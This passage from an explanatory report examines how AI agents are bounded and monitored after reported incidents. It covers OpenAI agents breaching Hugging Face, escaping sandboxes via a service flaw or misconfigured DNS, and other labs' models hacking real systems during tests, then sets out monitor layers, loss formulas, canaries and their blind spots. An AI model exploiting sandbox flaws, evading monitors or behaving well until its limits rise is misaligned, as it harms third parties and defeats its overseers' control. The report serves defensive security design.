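METR's investigation doesn't settle any of this. It didn't cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or OpenAI's plans to fix them, and it concentrated on 7 to 13 July. METR didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

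METR also had to delegate much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, because many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long. It found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The same model had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had given a misleading account. The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are probably about right, but the explanations of why the agents acted as they did are less certain.

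Separately, METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this.

A real incident in September is better evidence that the new monitors work, because OpenAI couldn't have adjusted the monitors for it beforehand. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

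Even so, the run apparently didn't stop. California sued OpenAI in November, and its complaint describes what seems to be the same incident. The state alleges that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, OpenAI had become much better at detection but was still slow to act.

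OpenAI also says that, in preliminary tests, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. This is a large improvement in behaviour, but it doesn't change what the agents could do. If 5% of the 20,000 agents in a test would otherwise misbehave, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about ten.

### Changes to isolation

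After the incident, OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment altogether. OpenAI also announced broader changes:

- Research systems may contact only an approved list of outside destinations.
- High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, either directly or through another service, except for a cached internet-access service that some of them need.
- High-risk code has to run in a virtual machine, which separates it from the computer underneath more strongly than an ordinary container does.
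- Two independent layers of network controls apply to these workloads, so breaking one isn't enough.
- OpenAI will isolate, restrict or replace any supporting services that the workloads can still reach.

In the new design, OpenAI assumes that an individual workload, service or machine may be compromised. It wants agents to have few or no ways out even if they take over a whole cluster of machines. This is much closer to a worst-case analysis than the old design, which depended on the package service having no exploitable flaws.

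The same analysis applies to the cached internet service, which is another shared service that agents can contact. In May, agents reached Hugging Face through an earlier web cache, found exposed credentials and used them to set up a relay to other sites. OpenAI found no connection between that episode and the July breach. If the new service gets its contents through a live internet connection, the worst case should include an agent taking control of the service.

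OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack its research systems regularly, to check that the limits hold. This should find many flaws and would be useful after network changes, when mistakes are likely. But as with the hired attackers in Anderson's report, a failed attack wouldn't show that the limits hold. The September escape happened after OpenAI had begun these changes.

### Changes to alerting

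Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding agents. Its misalignment monitors were not running in the cyber evaluations where the attack began. The system that the company described in October covers all training runs, evaluations and tool-using environments for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Diario TI describes four layers, which become more expensive as they go on:

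1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They err on the side of raising alarms, and a random 5% of the activity they don't flag goes to the next layer anyway.
2. A model reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened, using the full history if necessary.
4. For sensitive workloads, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

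NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that training runs for the most advanced models skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer. The random 5% is sensible because the company would otherwise never learn what the classifiers miss. Comparing transcripts with network logs also makes it harder for an agent to hide an action by falsifying its record.

The new rules on responding to alerts may matter more than the monitors, given what happened on 27 June. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas previously the default was to continue. The company is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to a page.

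An agent could still have up to 90 minutes to act before staff decide what to do, even if everyone meets OpenAI's targets. OpenAI aims to check training runs at least every 30 minutes and to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something, and staff then have 30 minutes to decide. On 11 July, Hugging Face's credentials were on the message board 26 minutes after its servers first disclosed internal data.

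### Misconfigured tests at other companies

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that, within weeks of the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

In Anthropic's case, the tests were misconfigured. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three of the company's models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. One of the models had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

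The error here, a misconfigured test, was simpler than the one behind the Hugging Face breach. In that breach, OpenAI's block on direct internet access worked, and the agents needed a previously unknown flaw in a permitted service to get around it. When a test is misconfigured, the limit people rely on may not exist, in which case a worst-case calculation based on it is wrong before the agent does anything. OpenAI's September escape also involved a misconfiguration.

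Misconfigurations are often easier to find than unknown flaws. Before starting the agents, someone can run an ordinary program inside the sandbox to try contacting outside addresses by every route the network offers, including DNS. Any reply shows the sandbox isn't closed.

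## How bounds and detection can work together

Limits on an agent's authority control how fast it can do harm, and detection controls how long the harm goes on. Multiplying the two gives a limit on the total:

Loss before a stop ≤ permitted rate of harm × (time to detect + time to act)

The accounts assistant can send at most £25,000 an hour through its payment tool. If someone notices a problem and stops the assistant within two hours of the first bad payment, the company loses at most £50,000. Without the hourly limit, an assistant making a £5,000 payment every second could send £36 million in those two hours, if the account held that much.

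A faster detector doesn't fully make up for a missing limit. Even if it were stopped after one minute, the assistant without an hourly limit could send £300,000, six times what the limited one could send in two hours.

Because the assistant can use its whole hourly allowance in seconds, the company has to round the delay up to whole hours. A stop after two hours and five minutes could cost £75,000.

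Real delays can be much longer. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took more than five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. The accounts assistant could send £150,000 in that time, compared with £50,000 in the 90 minutes that OpenAI's new rules allow. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) cites delays of 72 days, 84 days and about four months in detecting incidents or notifying the people affected. At £600,000 a day, the assistant could send £43.2 million in 72 days.

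### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that somebody detects the harm. If nobody does, only a cap on the total limits the loss. Suppose an anomaly detector leads to a stop within two hours in 90% of attacks, and a clerk who checks the bank statement every day finds the rest within 24 hours. The average loss per attack is then at most 0.9 × £50,000 + 0.1 × £600,000, or £105,000. An attacker may know what the detector misses, so the worst case is still £600,000.

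A company can rely less on detection by making the agent's access expire. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. If the assistant's payment login lasts two hours and only a person can renew it, the assistant can send at most £50,000 before someone must decide whether to renew the login. If that person renews it without checking what the assistant has done, the company again relies on the daily check.

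The formula also works only if harm builds up at a limited rate. Leaking a customer list takes one email, and stopping the agent afterwards doesn't bring the list back. A company can sometimes deal with this by delaying the agent's actions. If the payment service holds every payment for four hours and lets staff cancel it in that time, a stop within two hours prevents the whole loss. A stop after six hours limits the loss to £50,000, because only payments from the first two hours have gone out. Suppliers who expect their money within 30 days would hardly notice the delay. A delay also works for most email, but not for live chats with customers.

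Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 said that isolating one machine may not be enough to stop an agent that can use several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The delay in the formula therefore lasts until all the agent's credentials no longer work and any programs it left running have stopped. AWS recommends testing the whole stopping procedure every quarter.

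### Letting an alert lower the limit

An alert can restrict the agent instead of stopping it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected. For example, an alert about the accounts assistant could cut its limit from £25,000 an hour to one £1,000 payment an hour until someone investigates. If detection takes an hour and the investigation takes another, the company loses at most £26,000 instead of £50,000.

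This makes false alarms less disruptive, because the assistant can keep reading email and looking up invoices while it waits. The company can then use a more sensitive detector.

Raising limits after good behaviour is riskier. The agencies recommend giving agents more access and autonomy in stages, which is a sensible way to find mistakes early. However, an agent that pursues its own aims could behave well until its limit is high enough to serve them. The worst-case calculation should therefore use the highest limit the agent can reach without a new human decision.

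### Alarms that need no baseline

A worst-case bound rules out certain events. If the accounts assistant's network rules let it contact only the mail server, the ledger, the payment service and the file server, traffic from its sandbox to any other address means that the rules have failed or that someone has described them wrongly. An alarm for this traffic needs no learned baseline, so it works from the first day and doesn't need rebuilding when the provider replaces the model.

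These alarms also largely avoid the base-rate problem, where harmless sessions cause most of the alerts, because no session, harmless or not, can cause an event that a sound bound rules out. If a harmless session does set off an alarm, the alert is still useful because it reveals a mistake in the bound.

A blocked attempt to cross a bound is much less serious than a successful one. For example, a harmless program may try to contact an unlisted address to check for updates, and the firewall will block it. Traffic to an unlisted address that gets past the firewall deserves an immediate response.

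To detect such traffic, the company needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the mechanism being checked. A compromised payment service could make 50 payments an hour and report five, so the alarm should count payments in the bank's own records. The agencies recommend comparing several independent monitoring systems and isolating agents so that they can't write to the logs.

This kind of alarm might have helped in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's package service needed to connect to sites that distribute software, but probably not to most other sites. An alarm on connections to those other sites might have gone off on 26 May, when agents first used the service to reach the internet, more than six weeks before the breach.

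Companies can also plant decoys, called canaries, in places the agent should never reach. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* includes canaries in its summary of new US government guidance, as a way to catch agents that have escaped their intended boundaries. A reachability calculation can help companies decide where to put them. For example, the accounts assistant's path to the bank key ran through the company's server, so the company could leave a fake key there and ask the bank to report any attempt to use it. An agent that recognises the decoy will leave it alone, so an untouched canary is only weak evidence that the agent stayed within its boundaries.

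### Checking the assumptions continuously

The company can turn each assumption behind the £600,000 bound into a regular check:

| Assumption | Check |
|---|---|
| The payment service enforces its limits | Count payments in the bank's records, and regularly attempt a sixth payment of one penny to the company's own account |
| The assistant has only its four tools | Compare its current tools and permissions with the approved list |
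| The sandbox can contact only four services | Try other addresses from inside the sandbox, and look for their traffic outside it |
| Only administrators can change the nightly job's scripts | Compare the folder's permissions and contents with approved copies |
| The program that loads bank details rejects unapproved changes | Submit a fake change for an invented supplier |

Permissions change for ordinary reasons, so a single review before deployment isn't enough. An administrator might add the assistant to a staff group so it can read one document, and the group might also have access to the payroll. The agencies recommend logging every change in privileges and auditing regularly for drift. They also recommend comparing the list of approved agents with the agents actually running, and denying access to any that aren't on the list.

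Two changes that are each harmless can be dangerous together. Letting the assistant write to a new folder may be fine until another team sets up a program that runs any file saved there. To catch this, the company can repeat the reachability calculation after every change, including changes to programs that the assistant doesn't use directly. Since the calculation usually takes seconds, software could reject any change that raises the worst case above an approved limit.

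The interval between checks adds to the time it takes to detect a problem. Suppose somebody makes the nightly job's folder writable at 1:30 a.m., the job runs at 2:00 and the next check is at 2:30. The check will find the mistake half an hour after the job has run. It would be better for the job to check the folder's permissions just before it runs any script.

A check that stops reporting should count as a failed check. The new US guidance calls for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

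Under the guidance, developers should also make sure that monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart agents after an incident. National Law Review suggests replaying the incident as one way to test whether the new controls would have caught it. A replay is useful, but it tests only the route the agents took in that incident. It might not have found the separate flaw that agents used after OpenAI rebuilt its package service.

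### What these alarms miss

An alarm based on the bound can't detect harm that the design permits, such as a £4,900 payment to a dishonest supplier.

It also can't check an assumption that nobody has written down. If the analyst has never heard of the nightly job, no alarm will cover its folder. And an agent can misuse a service it has permission to use, as OpenAI's agents did with their message boards.

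Learned baselines and model reviewers are most useful for these remaining harms. They don't have to catch every bad action immediately if the limits keep the harm from each one small. For instance, if the company can tolerate a loss of £50,000, its detector could wait for several suspicious payments before alerting anyone, which would reduce false alerts.

### Runtime assurance in control engineering

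Control engineers have a similar way to use a complicated controller without having to trust it, called runtime assurance. Sha (2001) described a well-known version, the Simplex architecture. The lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity* show its three parts:

- a complex subsystem, which performs better but is less reliable;
- a simple subsystem, which performs less well but is highly reliable;
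- switching logic, which checks whether the system is safe and gives control to the simple subsystem if necessary.

Crenshaw (2008) describes a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of another. For example, a program could sort a list with fast, complicated code, then check that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails or the code takes too long, the program uses a slower method that has been proved correct. The final list is then correct no matter what the complicated code does, in the same way that a worst-case bound on an AI agent holds however badly the model behaves.

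In a physical system, the simple controller has to take over while it can still prevent an accident. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres, to stop. If the switching logic checks the car's position ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks. The simple controller therefore has to take over when the car is at least 42 metres from a wall.

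The accounts assistant needs a similar margin. Suppose the company can tolerate a loss of £100,000, and staff need up to two hours to stop the assistant by hand. They have to start before the payments that nobody has matched to a genuine invoice exceed £50,000, because another £50,000 could go out while they work. If the payment service can refuse payments immediately, the company can wait until the unmatched total reaches £100,000.

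Sha also questioned the common belief that building several different versions of software makes it more robust. According to Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, splitting resources between versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. A simple, reliable core matters more than the amount of diversity.

Dividing testing among several versions of a system can make it less reliable than a single version that gets all the testing. The lecture slides use *e*^(−λ*t*) for the chance that a system runs for time *t* without failing, where λ is its failure rate. If λ*t* is 0.1, the chance is 90.5%. Suppose developers instead build three versions, and each gets a third of the testing and has three times the failure rate. Each version then has a 74.1% chance of running for time *t* without failing, and the chance that a majority do so is only 83.3%, even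 if they fail independently.

Three language models that vote on each payment would have another weakness, because the same misleading email could fool all of them. A payment limit is much closer to Sha's simple core.

### Where the analogy with agents fails

The analogy works well for the accounts assistant. The payment service can check each payment with simple logic, and if the assistant misbehaves, a clerk or a short script could pay the urgent invoices. AWS recommends circuit breakers for the same purpose. They detect when an agent is unavailable and send dependent work along a safe alternative path.

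Many other agents have no safe fallback action. Suppose an alarm goes off when an agent has moved half of a company's customer records from one database to another. Stopping could leave staff with two incomplete sets of records, but continuing might do more damage. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air either, but engineers can design a simple controller that keeps it level, whereas an arbitrary office task has no obvious equivalent.

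A software action can also turn a safe situation into a disastrous one in a single step, such as deleting a backup, whereas a car approaches a wall gradually. The switching logic therefore has to check each action before it runs, as Baheri and Wei's filter does. This requires a reliable prediction of what the action will do. Engineers can often use the laws of motion to predict what a physical system will do, but nobody can reliably predict what a button on an unfamiliar website will do.

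An AI agent, unlike a car, may search for flaws in its own safety controls. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US guidance that National Law Review summarises, tells developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. The switching logic that supervises an agent therefore has to withstand attacks by that agent.

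Designers can sometimes create a fallback by making the work reversible. The agent could copy the customer records while the old database stays in use, and a person could switch to the new one at the end. If an alarm goes off before the switch, staff can delete the copy.

### Four kinds of deployment

The right mixture of methods depends on the agent's job. The table below gives rough judgements rather than measurements:

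| Deployment | How tight the bound can be | How stable the baseline is | Cost of bounding | Cost of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow, such as sending patients to the right department | Tight, because the agent has a short list of actions | Stable until the model or workflow changes | Writing the specification, with little loss of usefulness | Collecting clean runs and rebuilding the baseline after updates |
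| Narrow assistant, such as the accounts assistant | Tight for payments, loose for what people do after reading its messages | Fairly stable for the order of tools, less so for amounts and recipients | Writing limits for each tool, and sending exceptions to staff | Choosing features for each tool and reviewing harmless novelties, such as new suppliers |
| Coding agent in a sandbox | Fairly tight at the sandbox's edge if outside connections are few, very loose inside | Unstable inside, steadier at the edge | Supplying software in advance and reviewing code before anyone runs it elsewhere | Many false alerts inside the sandbox, few at its edge |
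| Open-ended agent with a browser | Very loose if it has saved logins | Unstable, because its tasks and websites keep changing | Losing access to sites and accounts that make it useful | Running a model reviewer often and having people ready to respond |

For the fixed workflow, a specification provides most of the protection. The accounts assistant needs limits on payments first, then a detector for unusual recipients and amounts.

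It is probably best to let the coding agent do almost anything inside the sandbox and concentrate on what leaves it. Strange commands are a normal part of programming, so an alarm for every one would be exhausting.

The open-ended agent depends most on detection, but some limits are still easy to set. The company can give it a fresh browser without saved logins, a card with a £200 limit and a separate email address. These limits don't make the agent safe to leave alone all day, but they do rule out some of the worst outcomes, such as a £20,000 purchase on that card.

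### What official guidance recommends

Government agencies mostly recommend both methods, with limits on access as the foundation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners ask companies to give agents the fewest privileges they need, then monitor them with "rules or behavioural baselines" that can trigger an alert or a pause. They also advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, a much stricter limit than most of the designs above would impose.

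The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It calls for network controls, with a strict list of permitted addresses where possible and a monitored gateway for traffic, and for limits on communication between agents. Both measures would have been relevant to OpenAI's package service. According to National Law Review's summary of the section on detection, developers should define each agent's intended boundary and scope, then monitor for unexpected activity. This is closer to an alarm for crossing a defined bound than to one for departing from a learned baseline.

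NIST also published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth and three colleagues. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the tenets call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for separating what an agent may do from what it decides to try. They also call for deterministic access decisions, so that the same request always gets the same answer. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet.

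Industry advice is similar. In another document, AWS says security starts with deterministic controls outside the agent's reasoning. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed the responses to NIST's request for information and found that the most common requests included a deterministic enforcement layer, narrowly scoped credentials and runtime monitoring with rollback.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The security company Aikido summarises the recommended measures against rogue agents as strict governance, sandboxing, behavioural monitoring and kill switches, without ranking them.

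The guidance differs on what counts as an incident. The Technology Policy Institute reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The October guidance defines a new kind of incident, in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. It doesn't treat prompt injection as the primary cause of such an incident, because in an injection an attacker instructs the agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners cover both prompt injection and misaligned goals.

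Knowing whether the model or an attacker was responsible for a suspicious payment may help investigators, but it shouldn't affect the alarms, because staff usually have to stop the payment before they can tell which it was.

The agencies also differ on how to stop agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people by default. The US guidance, as National Law Review summarises it, calls for automatically shutting down the affected agents and pausing similar ones. Automatic shutdown makes the delay in the formula much shorter, but a false alarm then stops many agents at once. It seems most suitable for events that should never happen, such as traffic to an unlisted address.

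Another disagreement is about where to monitor. Parnes objects to NIST's emphasis and wants baselines in the systems that agents act on. These systems may well have steadier patterns than the agents, and their owners can't see a developer's logs. Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the July intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. Parnes co-founded a security company and has a commercial interest in this kind of monitoring, but the argument seems sound, and it doesn't conflict with limiting agents at the source.

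NIST plans to publish more detailed advice. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to select security controls for different kinds of AI system, and lists single agents and groups of agents among its proposed uses. In an outline of the series, NIST (2026) put the volume on agents last and planned to finish all volumes in 2027.
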